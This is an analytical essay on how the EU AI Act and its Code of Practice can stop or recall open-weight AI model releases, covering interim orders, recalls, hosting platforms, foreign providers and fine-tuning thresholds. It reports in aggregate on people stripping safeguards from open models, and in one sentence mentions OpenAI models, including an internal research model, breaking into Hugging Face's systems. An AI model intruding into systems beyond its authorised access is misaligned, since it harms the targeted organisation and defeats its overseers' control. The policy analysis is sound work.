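In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the decision to publish weights rests solely on the developer's judgement. They describe OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models as tied to a "moving target", and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. They propose shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, under which the weights of some models might be available only to verified users.

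"Solely" overstates a signatory's freedom, since it must involve outside evaluators and explain itself to the AI Office. But the chapter leaves the most important choice, how much risk is acceptable, to a company that wants to release the model and can't take the weights back afterwards. That is a good reason for the Commission to set at least a few common tiers for open release, starting with biological weapons, where companies already have thresholds it could build on.

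Open-weight developers could object that the chapter is unworkable for them. If safeguards must withstand fine-tuning and no known safeguard does so reliably, a provider may have no acceptable way to publish a model that reaches a dangerous tier. Testing would also be difficult, since few developers have OpenAI's tools or could spend a million dollars attacking their own model. Two well-known open-weight developers responded differently to the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, although this alone doesn't show that it objected to these requirements, while Mistral AI supported the Code.

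The chapter softens some of this. Safeguards need only be "sufficiently" robust, and how robust depends on the remaining risk. Smaller companies can submit less detailed Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. A provider can publish a model without attack-resistant safeguards if the model stays below every dangerous tier even after serious fine-tuning. The objection is largely correct for more capable models, but that isn't clearly a flaw in the Code, since a procedure meant to keep risks acceptable should sometimes lead a provider to keep the weights private.

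## Can the AI Office stop a release before the weights are published?

The AI Act has no licensing step. Unless the Commission intervenes, a provider can publish the weights of a systemic-risk model without its approval and without waiting for the AI Office to read the Model Report. Under EU medicines law, by contrast, a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has authorised it.

To intervene in time, the Commission would probably have to use Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation, which allows urgent temporary orders. But these orders require evidence that the provider has infringed the Act, and that evidence may be hard to find before the model is released.

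### What the Office knows beforehand

The Office's main early warning is the notification a provider must send when it knows its model will cross the compute threshold. According to Recital 112 of the AI Act, this lets the Office anticipate a release and lets the provider start talking to the Office early. The recital mentions planned open-source releases in particular because compliance measures may be harder to carry out once the model is public. The European Commission says in its FAQ that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before such a release, and it expects discussions to start early in development.

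But the notification may contain very little. The European Commission's guidelines ask in particular for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and how the provider estimated it. They don't ask when the provider plans to release the model or whether it will publish the weights. The Office might therefore learn in January that a company is training a model with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP without knowing that anyone will be able to download it in June. Adding questions about the release date and the weights to the notification form would fix this.

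Until then, the Office has to rely on requests. It can use an information request to find out the planned release date, the form of release and any test results so far. Once the model is trained, the Office can also request access to it and run an evaluation. This access is more useful before an open release, when the Office can't yet download the weights.

The tech industry association CCIA Europe wants access to a model to be a last resort, partly because weights and source code are sensitive trade secrets. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) also calls for stronger security rules for the officials and experts who handle them. The trade secret argument is weak for weights that a provider is about to publish. The provider still has good reason to worry about security, because a leak from the Office or one of its experts would release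 the model before anyone had finished testing it.

Neither an information request nor an evaluation stops the release, so the provider can publish the weights while its answer is still due or while the Office is still testing the model.

These powers apply to "providers", a term that should include a company that intends to place its model on the market. A company preparing its first release might also argue that the powers don't apply yet because, read literally, it isn't a provider until it uploads the weights. But then it would never have to notify the Commission before that release, although Article 52 clearly expects it to.

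### A hypothetical release in June 2027

Suppose a company has signed the Code of Practice and plans to publish a model's weights on Tuesday 1 June 2027, without hosting the model first. It might estimate on 11 January, before the main training run, that the model will exceed the threshold. Or it might expect the model to stay just below the threshold, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in its main training run, and find out on 3 May that extra training will take it over. The table gives the latest date for each step in both cases.

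| Step | Company knows on 11 January | Company finds out on 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | 25 January | 17 May |
| Confirm the Framework | 22 February | 18 May |
| Give the Office access to the Framework | 1 March | 25 May |
| Publish the weights | 1 June | 1 June |
| Submit the Model Report | 1 June | 1 June |
| Submit the Model Report with the longest delay | 22 June | 22 June |

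Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the company must confirm its Framework, the risk-management document for all its models, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first. If the company notifies the Commission on 17 May and releases the model before 14 June, the four weeks would end after the release, so it has to meet the two-week limit. It then has five business days to give the Office access, so the Office might see the Framework only a week before the upload.

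A company that already has systemic-risk models will normally have a Framework. It must include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The Office could use these estimates to decide which upcoming releases to examine, though the Framework won't contain the new model's test results.

The Office receives the test results in the Model Report. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the Office access to this report by the time it places the model on the market. The company could therefore meet the deadline by sharing it just before uploading the weights, which would leave the Office no time to read the report or act on it before release.

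The company can also postpone the report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the example, the full report would then arrive on 22 June, three weeks after the weights were published. Before the release, the Office would have at most the interim report.

The interim report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, how it decided to proceed, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training technique. But it doesn't have to include the evaluation results, samples of the model's outputs, a description of the safeguards and their limitations, or any reports by outside evaluators. Without these, the Office would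 not have the evidence to check the company's reasoning.

Letting a company delay its report until after release seems a reasonable concession for a hosted model, because the company can still limit access later, but it removes most of the report's value as a check on an open-weight release. The Office can't refuse the delay for every open release, since planning to publish weights isn't a sign of bad faith. The Code should probably rule out the delay for open-weight models and require their reports a few weeks before publication. Until it does, the Office can request the test results separately if it knows about the release.

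The Office would also need time for its own tests. If they took 20 business days, which the Code considers appropriate for most outside evaluations, the Office would have to start by about 3 May to finish before 1 June. A company that notified the Commission in January might well have a trained version ready by then. In the other case, the company only learns on 3 May that its model will cross the threshold, and it can wait another two weeks before notifying the Commission.

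The deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report bind only companies that have signed the Code. Other companies must still notify the Commission and comply with the Act, but they have no fixed deadline for sending the Office a risk assessment.

### The power to order a halt

The European Commission can order interim measures under Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It has to adopt a decision, and it must meet three conditions:

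- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers.
- The Commission has made a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach although the Commission hasn't fully investigated it.
- The Commission hasn't yet opened proceedings that may lead to a fine.

A whistleblower's documents or the provider's own test results could be enough for the Commission to act, if they showed both a serious risk and an apparent breach. The Commission doesn't need to have completed an evaluation, and nobody needs to have been harmed. The provision isn't limited to systemic-risk models.

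Urgency should be fairly easy to show once a provider has announced a date for publishing the weights. Even if the damage might be a year away, the chance to prevent it ends with the upload. The risk of serious damage is harder to establish, because the Commission would need some reason to think people could do something dangerous with this particular model. Good evidence would be a test in which a fine-tuned version gave novices meaningful help with a biological weapon.

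The word "including" suggests that the Commission can also order less than a complete ban. It could tell a provider to postpone publishing the weights while still allowing it to offer the model through its own servers. This would preserve much of the model's value to customers, and the provider could still publish the weights later if the concern proved unfounded.

The timing condition is odd. If the Commission opened proceedings because a provider had given false answers, and then discovered that the model was dangerous, it might have lost its power to order interim measures, at least over the same conduct. It would therefore have to issue any urgent order before opening proceedings. Article 5(3) doesn't specify what happens to the order once proceedings open, but it would make little sense for it to lapse just as the Commission began to investigate properly.

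Like Article 93, it sets no maximum duration for an order and no conditions for lifting one. This could matter a great deal to a company that sells hosting or support for its open models, since a delay of a few months may let a competitor overtake it.

As with a broken commitment, it is unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for defying the order, because an order under the Implementing Regulation may not count as a measure "requested under Article 93". The Commission could fine the provider for the infringement behind the order, or could try to base the order on Article 93 as well. Article 93 mentions restricting a model's availability, which might cover a model that isn't available yet. Either way, the fine would come after the upload. The Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings before imposing one.

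### What can a company infringe before a release?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Recital 25 applies the same exclusion to product-oriented research, so a company keeps it even if it plans to sell or publish the result. On a strict reading, a company that has trained a dangerous model and done nothing to reduce its risks hasn't infringed the Act as long as it hasn't released the model. The Commission would then have no infringement on which to base an order.

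The European Commission reads the Act differently in its guidelines. It considers that a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and that the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and mitigate risks continuously from then on, with more thorough measures before key decisions. Publishing the weights is surely a key decision. In its FAQ, the Commission accepts that Article 2(8) applies "as a general matter", but argues that some duties apply while a company is developing a model it intends to market. Its examples are the duties to notify the Commission, document training and testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks.

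The strength of this argument depends on which duty the company has breached. Failing to notify the Commission is the clearest infringement that can happen before a release, because the notification deadline doesn't depend on the release date. Still, it would be odd to block a release only because a notification was late. Article 5(3) doesn't expressly require the infringement to have caused the risk, but an order would be much easier to defend if the two were connected, for example if the company had withheld the notification so that nobody would test the model before the weights were published.

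If the company is already a provider, refusing to answer an information request, or answering it falsely, should also count as an infringement. The Office can therefore prepare for a release by asking for the safety tests and setting a deadline before the planned release date. An honest answer would show whether there is a serious risk.

The most important infringement is failing to mitigate the model's risks, but it is also the most open to dispute. Article 55 covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a systemic-risk model, and the Commission takes this to mean that the duty applies during development. A company could reply that the phrase describes where the risks come from, not when the duty starts, and that it has until the day of release to deal with them.

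Some infringements can only happen at release. A foreign company that hasn't appointed an EU representative, for example, breaks the rule requiring one only when it uploads the weights. If a company announces that it will publish a very capable model tomorrow and admits that it has done no adversarial testing, it will almost certainly infringe the Act tomorrow, but Article 5(3) requires a finding "of an infringement" and doesn't mention an imminent one. A court might read the provision more broadly, because a power to prevent a release would be of little use if the Commission always had to wait for the release. But an implementing regulation can't widen the Act, so this argument can't overcome Article 2(8) by itself.

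The Commission's reading still seems the better one. If Article 2(8) excluded everything before a release, Article 52 would make no sense. The exclusion is for research, testing and development, and deciding to release a finished model to the public is none of these. But the Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

Even if the Court agreed with the Commission, stopping a careful company before a release would be as hard as stopping it afterwards under Article 93, because its only possible infringement would be judging the remaining risk too leniently. The Commission would also have to make a prima facie finding of that infringement within days. Article 5(3) is therefore likely to work better against careless or dishonest companies than against those that reached a different conclusion from the Commission about a dangerous model.

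### When the model is already in use

Much of this difficulty disappears if the company hosts the model before publishing the weights. Under the guidelines, offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the market, just as offering it for download does. From then on, Article 2(8) no longer excludes the model, the company is certainly a provider, and all its duties apply. The Commission could find that the provider had already failed to mitigate the model's risks and order it not to publish the weights.

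The time between a model's hosted release and the publication of its weights may be short. For Kimi K3 it was ten days, ending a week before the Commission's powers began. A company that withholds the weights at first, as the Code suggests, also gives the Commission a clearer basis for an order than one that publishes them immediately. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny might therefore skip the hosted phase and lose the chance to learn from how people use the model.

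A company may also use a model in-house for months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. The question of whether the Act covers such use became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites the case and warns companies not to assume that the Act does not cover models they keep in-house.

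The argument for covering these models depends on the difference between a model and an AI system. The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, including for their own use. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Pistillo points out that companies usually do this with their internal models, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work. On this view, an unreleased model that runs a company's internal coding assistant could already be on the market in the legal sense.

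A company could object that using a model in-house falls outside the Act, because Article 2 mentions only placing models on the market, not putting them into service. Pistillo finds this unpersuasive, partly because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. This point about the Act's purpose is sensible, but much of the argument for covering in-house use still relies on a recital rather than an article.

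Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's FAQ treats systemic-risk models as excluded from this exception. If that is right, the exception wouldn't help most of the companies whose releases the Office might want to stop.

Finally, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. A small model trained to study how deception arises would probably qualify. A large model that a company intends to publish as the next version of its main product almost certainly wouldn't, even if its researchers also use it for experiments.

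If Pistillo's argument is correct, a company whose engineers in Paris have used an unreleased systemic-risk model since March must already comply with Article 55 when it prepares to publish the weights in June. The Commission could then find an infringement without showing that the duty applies during development. The argument is weaker if all the engineers work in Beijing or San Francisco, because putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if someone in the EU uses the system's output, but that reading is further from the Act's text. The argument is therefore least reliable for the Chinese developers behind many of the leading open-weight models.

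### Should the Commission have this power?

The Commission invited comments on its draft of the Implementing Regulation between 12 March and 9 April 2026 (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026). Uuk, responding for the Future of Life Institute, strongly supported Article 5(3). He argued that failures in a general-purpose model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it, and that the precautionary principle in EU law favours acting swiftly against serious risks. He also wanted the text to state explicitly that it covers models already on the market, and to allow interim measures after proceedings have opened, but the final version does neither.

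CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete the provision. It argued that EU law allows such measures only against AI systems, not models. A court may have to settle that question. CCIA Europe also warned that an order against a model could disrupt many applications built on it, and could be technically unworkable for open-source models.

These practical objections are much stronger after a release than before it. Before release, nobody outside the company has built anything on the weights, although some may have made plans or be using a hosted version. Withholding the weights is also technically easy. If anything, the objections are reasons for the Commission to act early when it has good evidence.

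The complaint about fairness is stronger. CCIA Europe objected that providers had no right to be heard before an order, and asked that the rules at least include that right and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final Article 5(3) contains neither, though general EU law may still require a hearing. A provider usually knows its model far better than the Office does, and could point out, for instance, that an alarming result came from a version it doesn't intend to release.

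A hearing carries a risk specific to open weights, because a provider that learns the Commission is considering an order could publish the weights within minutes, before the Commission decides. Most companies probably wouldn't, given the possible fines and damage to their reputation, but if even one did, no later order could undo the release. The Commission could address this by first ordering a pause of a week or two, hearing the provider during that time, and then either lifting the order or extending it with full reasons. A mistaken order would then delay the provider only briefly, and the provider could still correct the Commission's evidence before any longer ban.

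## What can a restriction or recall achieve once the weights have been downloaded?

If a provider publishes a model's weights before the Commission intervenes, the Commission can still request under Article 93 that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Many companies would probably stop using the model, but the Commission has little direct power over the people and companies that hold or host copies of it.

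### Withdrawing and recalling a file

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from being offered on the EU market. Recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

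Article 93 uses the same words for models without defining them again, so a court would probably adapt the existing definitions. Withdrawal fits an open-weight model fairly well, because the provider can take down its download page and stop offering the model through its own servers, so that nobody new can get it from the provider.

Recall is poorly suited to open-weight models because someone who sends a file back can keep a copy, and the provider has no way to disable downloaded weights. The definition of recall also covers only copies held by deployers, so it may not cover a hobbyist who runs the model at home.

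Since a recall only has to aim at these results, a provider could presumably comply by taking reasonable steps, even if most copies survive. It could publish a warning, write to the business users it knows and ask everyone to delete the model. Uploaders to Hugging Face can require people to accept a licence and give their contact details before downloading a model (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating model marketplaces*). A provider that had done this could write to everyone who downloaded the model there, but not to people who got it from somebody else's copy.

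If the licence let the provider end everyone's permission after a recall, the provider could also ask hosting sites to remove copies that breached the licence. The MIT licence has no such clause and expressly allows people to share the files, so a provider with a permissive licence may have less control over other people's copies than one with a restrictive licence. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

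The Commission's powers concern the EU market, so a provider might argue that blocking downloads from EU internet addresses is enough to comply. People can get around such a block in minutes with a virtual private network. The Commission would do better to request worldwide removal of the official download, but a provider could dispute whether the Act allows such a request.

### What happens to the copies

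If the Commission requested a recall of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Moonshot would delete its official repositories, stop serving the model in the EU and stop publishing fixes for it. Other people's uploads, including retrained or compressed versions, would stay online until the uploader or the hosting site removed them. Companies that run K3 on their own servers for paying customers could keep running it, as could anyone with a private copy.

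People have copied and altered earlier open-weight models on a large scale. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers models on Hugging Face, from January 2024 to early March 2026, whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. It reports 3,471 uncompressed originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, which other accounts repackaged about 1,800 times. Only 24% of the accounts that made such models also redistributed them, so closing a maker's account would leave most of the copies in place.

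*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The most downloaded, at about 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a small model that Mistral AI itself released without safety training. Downloads can exceed the number of people who have the model, since one company's servers may fetch it many times. But even if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, there would still be about 20,000 copies.

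Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release, even though OpenAI had tested the model unusually carefully. Such versions have become easier to make since November 2025, when a tool called Heretic began letting people remove a model's refusals with a single command. 10a Labs found that the number of new versions without safeguards, not counting copies, then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

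Past takedowns had mixed results. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. The weights were leaked as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass a file to one another without a central server. Meta sent takedown requests to sites with copies, but the model kept circulating.

Hosting sites also make different decisions about similar files. In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face removed models related to Chinese leader Xi Jinping, including at least one that imitated his voice. According to Gorwa and Veale, Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar voice models in 2021, but GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide, and many stayed accessible from Europe.

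In a more recent case, the account Triangle104 disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. It had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, 11% of those 10a Labs had counted. Its disappearance must have made some versions harder to find. But Triangle104 had made its copies from other people's public models, and anyone with the same originals could make them again.

These figures probably overstate how widely a systemic-risk model would spread, because most of the models behind them are small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a gaming computer. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 670 gigabytes, which would take about 15 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. Even at half a byte per parameter, running it would require at least five graphics processors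 with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Fewer people can store and run a very large model at home than a small one, so more of its users depend on companies that host it, which makes a restriction or recall more effective. Such an order doesn't help much against a well-funded attacker, who could download the file in about nine minutes on a 10-gigabit connection and rent processors to run the model.

### Can the law reach hosting platforms?

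Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission send its requests only to providers. Hugging Face isn't the provider of the models its users upload. It isn't clearly a distributor either, because the Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI system available, not a model. Gorwa and Veale warned that treating such platforms as distributors would conflict with EU rules that limit their liability for what users upload. They concluded that these platforms fall between the AI Act and the EU's platform law.

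The Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's platform law, protects a host from liability for illegal content as long as the host doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. The Commission or anyone else could notify Hugging Face of a copy of a recalled model. But a request under Article 93 of the AI Act applies to one provider, and it's doubtful that it makes everyone else's copies illegal. The Digital Services Act also sets conditions for takedown orders, but the power to issue them must come from another law, and the AI Act contains no such power for models.

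For products, the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation allows national authorities to act against online content when they have no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk (EUR-Lex, 2024). They can require the removal of content that refers to a dangerous product, or require a warning to users. If that fails, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site.

In July 2026, legislators gave the AI Office these powers too, but only over the AI systems it supervises, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. If a chatbot that Moonshot built on K3 posed a serious risk, the Office could order Moonshot to make the chatbot inoperable and could have its download pages removed. It is unclear whether the Office could do the same for K3's weights.

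The takedown power doesn't cover systemic-risk models that the Commission has recalled, even though the Office is much more likely to need a platform's help with weights that other people have uploaded than with a company's own chatbot, which the company can usually switch off itself. Legislators could extend the power to cover these recalled models.

The main argument against such a power is that authorities might use it to suppress lawful research or speech. Hugging Face cited a licence term against political use to justify one of the Xi Jinping removals, although some people would regard the model as legitimate satire. Gorwa and Veale suggest that any rules for these platforms should cover complaints, due process and transparency. The power seems worth having if it comes with those safeguards and the Commission must first show a serious risk.

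For now, the Commission would have to rely mostly on cooperation. That could work quite well with Hugging Face, whose 2023 content policy banned anything that breaks applicable law or promotes weapons development. In 2022 it blocked GPT-4chan, a model trained on hateful posts, without a legal order, although its chief executive had at first been willing to keep the model online with more warnings. A willing platform could also remove many copies fairly quickly, because just three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions that 10a Labs counted.

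### Who supervises the products built on a model?

Many people use an open-weight model only through a system that a company has built on it. Article 75, as amended in July 2026, divides the supervision of these systems between the AI Office and national authorities (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75 AI Act*). The AI Office has exclusive competence over a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. It also supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National market surveillance authorities still supervise most other systems.

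The table shows how this would work for Kimi K3.

| Situation | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Moonshot publishes K3's weights | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Moonshot offers a chatbot built on K3 | AI Office |
| Moonshot builds K3 into a medical device | National authority |
| Another company sells a customer-service tool built on K3 | National authority |
| Another company builds K3 into a very large online platform | AI Office |
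| Someone runs K3 at home for private purposes | Usually nobody |

The medical device is one exception to the same-company rule. Others include critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision.

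This division suits closed models better than open-weight ones. The developer of a closed model often also makes the main product built on it, so the AI Office supervises both. With an open-weight model, hundreds of unrelated companies may build products without the developer knowing. If the model were recalled, authorities in up to 27 countries would be responsible for dealing with those products.

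Those authorities couldn't ban a product just because it contains a recalled model. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, they must act if a product is liable to compromise its users' health or safety, or breaks EU product rules. A customer-service tool built on K3 may do neither, even if K3 could help someone else make a biological weapon. An authority might argue that the tool poses a wider risk to the public, but it would have to base that argument on the tool itself, not on other people's copies of K3. The regulation also expressly bars authorities from finding a serious risk merely because the company could have used a safer model.

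National authorities and the AI Office can help each other, but some of the deadlines are long. If a national authority can't get the information it needs about a model to investigate a high-risk system, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. This matters more for open-weight models, because a company that downloaded the weights may have no contact with the developer. A national authority can also ask the Office to act against a system the Office supervises, such as Moonshot's own chatbot. The Office then has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers.

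A recall would still influence many companies that the Commission can't order to stop using K3. A bank or hospital would probably replace K3 once the Commission had declared it dangerous, because customers and insurers would object and continued use would be harder to defend in court if something went wrong. A small company that had built its product around K3 might have more trouble switching, and might wait until an authority told it to stop.

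### What an order can still do

An order can make a model less convenient to get, and convenience seems to matter a good deal. 10a Labs also studied 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. People were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before people used Heretic to produce many new models, but it coincided with improvements to Ollama, a tool that downloads and runs a model with one command. Of the applications, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

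If 10a Labs is right that ease of use drove this growth, removing a model from Ollama and the main Hugging Face accounts could prevent many people from using it, even if copies remained elsewhere. But the only evidence for this explanation is timing, and better open-weight models, which also came out in 2025, may have contributed to the growth. The evidence also applies more to casual developers than to serious criminals, who would look harder for copies.

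A recall of K3 could also prevent Moonshot from publishing an upgraded K3, because the Commission counts later versions as the same model, though it could not prevent Moonshot from publishing a new model trained from scratch. Other people could keep improving their own copies of K3. Most businesses would probably move to newer models within a year or two, but an old model that can help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous after they did.

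A restriction or recall may affect later releases more than the model it covers. A provider that has lost a model's European customers and perhaps paid a fine has a reason to test its next model more carefully, or to host it for a while before publishing the weights. Other providers would also learn what level of risk the Commission won't accept, particularly if it published its reasons. The deterrent is weaker for a company that earns little in the EU.

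An order does almost nothing to stop someone who already has a copy and intends to cause harm. The Commission might not even learn whether the recall had helped. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open-weight model, because no one records the user's activity and the user can switch off any watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model's output.

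A public order could make things worse for a while, because people would learn which model is dangerous and have a reason to download it before it disappears. The Commission can't avoid this entirely, since it has to warn the companies that use the model and the people who might have to deal with an attack. It could reduce the problem by asking Hugging Face, Ollama and the largest hosting companies to remove the model a few hours before it announces the order, and by not explaining in the announcement how to elicit the dangerous capability.

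## Do the powers reach foreign providers and people who modify a model?

The Commission can send a request to a provider anywhere in the world, or fine it, but has much less power over a company with no office, staff or money in the EU. Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, some of which may have no such presence there. People who modify a published model pose a different problem because the Commission usually doesn't regard them as providers, wherever they live.

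### When does an upload reach the EU market?

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's guidelines give an example of placing a model on the market: uploading it for the first time to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". If several organisations jointly have a model developed, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them.

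The Commission would almost certainly treat Moonshot AI as placing a model on the EU market when it publishes the weights on Hugging Face under a licence that Europeans can accept. Moonshot could argue that a page doesn't target the EU just because people there can open it. The guidelines refer to the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, which does require an online offer to target EU buyers. But a worldwide licence from a company that also sells access to its models seems to go beyond making a page accessible in Europe. A Chinese university that posted a model on a Chinese site, with documentation only in Chinese, would have a better argument.

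A model can also reach the EU through someone else's product. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model only to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in France. Under the guidelines, the model is on the EU market too, and the developer is its provider unless it clearly excluded the EU.

### A representative in the EU

If Kimi K3 is over the compute threshold, the open-source exemption from Article 54 doesn't apply to it, and Moonshot needs a representative in the EU.

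According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the mandate must let the AI Office contact the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. The Office can therefore send questions and requests for technical documentation to a representative in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that the role involves more than receiving correspondence and adds to a provider's costs and possible liability.

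Foreign companies already face similar duties to appoint a representative under the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices (Friedl, 2025), and some firms offer representation as a service. One such firm, Prighter, shows the Chinese developers MiniMax and Kling AI among its customers on its page *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act*, but the page doesn't specify whether Prighter represents either of them under the AI Act.

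A representative doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay a fine. Article 101 allows fines on providers and doesn't mention their representatives. The representative also has only the documents the provider has given it, and it can't stop an upload.

### Collecting fines and getting access abroad

Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce its fines through the courts of the Member States. It can try to collect from a company's bank accounts or property in the EU, and perhaps from money that European customers owe the company. Outside the EU, it would depend on foreign courts, and a Chinese court seems very unlikely to enforce such a fine against a Chinese AI company.

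Some Chinese developers could lose much more than others. Alibaba works with the German industrial company Siemens, which has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its software, so a fine or a restriction could hurt an established business. A smaller company that earns nearly all its money in China could ignore a €15 million fine, stop selling in the EU and keep its weights online.

The EU can get access to a foreign provider's open-weight model more easily than it can collect a fine, at least after the model is released. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. Neither body needs a developer's permission to download the weights.

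The Office needs the developer's cooperation to get training records, internal test results and unreleased versions. A Chinese developer might refuse by citing China's Data Security Law, which bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The developer could argue that the AI Office is such a body. This wouldn't excuse it under EU law, but it could delay an answer for months. The Office's reach is therefore weakest before a release, when the weights are still on a server in China and an order could achieve the most.

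### Licences that exclude the EU

Some developers use licences to try to keep their models out of the EU. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model from June 2025, doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea, and forbids using the model there. With 13 billion active parameters, this model is almost certainly far below the systemic-risk threshold, but Tencent could use the same clause for a larger one.

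Meta's exclusion for its multimodal Llama 4 models is narrower, because it does not apply to the end users of finished products. An American company can therefore build a product on one of these models and sell it to Europeans.

This difference could determine who the provider is. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that supplied a model outside the EU isn't responsible for the model reaching the EU market if it excluded that market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use, including in AI systems meant for the EU. Tencent's wording seems to meet this standard, but Meta's probably doesn't because it allows some products that the guidelines require a developer to exclude.

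If the developer has properly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a system for the EU market, that company counts as the provider of the model. Suppose a start-up in Lisbon sells a customer-service tool based on Hunyuan-A13B. It would have to publish a summary of the training content, which only Tencent knows, and document training it had no part in. If the model posed systemic risk, the start-up would also have to evaluate it and reduce its risks. It would also be breaching Tencent's licence, so most companies that take legal advice would choose another model.

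The rule works fairly well against products, but it does little about the weights, which people in Europe can download from the same page as everyone else. A developer could exclude the EU in the licence of a dangerous model, publish the weights worldwide and claim that it has no obligations under EU law. If nobody then sold a product based on the model in the EU, the Commission might have no provider to act against.

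The exclusion probably should not work this way. The guidelines describe it for a model that a developer first supplies to another company outside the EU, not for a public download page that Europeans can use. The Commission could argue that such a page supplies the model for use in the EU whatever the licence states, especially if the developer knows many Europeans are downloading it. It would help if the guidelines also required the developer to block downloads from the EU. People could get around the block, but a developer that refused to add one would struggle to claim it had excluded the EU.

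### When does modifying a model make someone its provider?

The guidelines treat a person who modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, which a developer trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this took:

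6 × (100 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

One third of this is 10^25 FLOP, so someone who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than that. The table compares four modifications with this threshold.

| Modification | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning away the refusals, with 15 million tokens | 9 × 10^18 | About one millionth |
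| Fine-tuning on biology, with 300 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^20 | About 1/56,000 |
| An attack with $1 million of rented computing | About 7 × 10^23 | About 7% |
| Further general training, with 17 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 | Just over the line |

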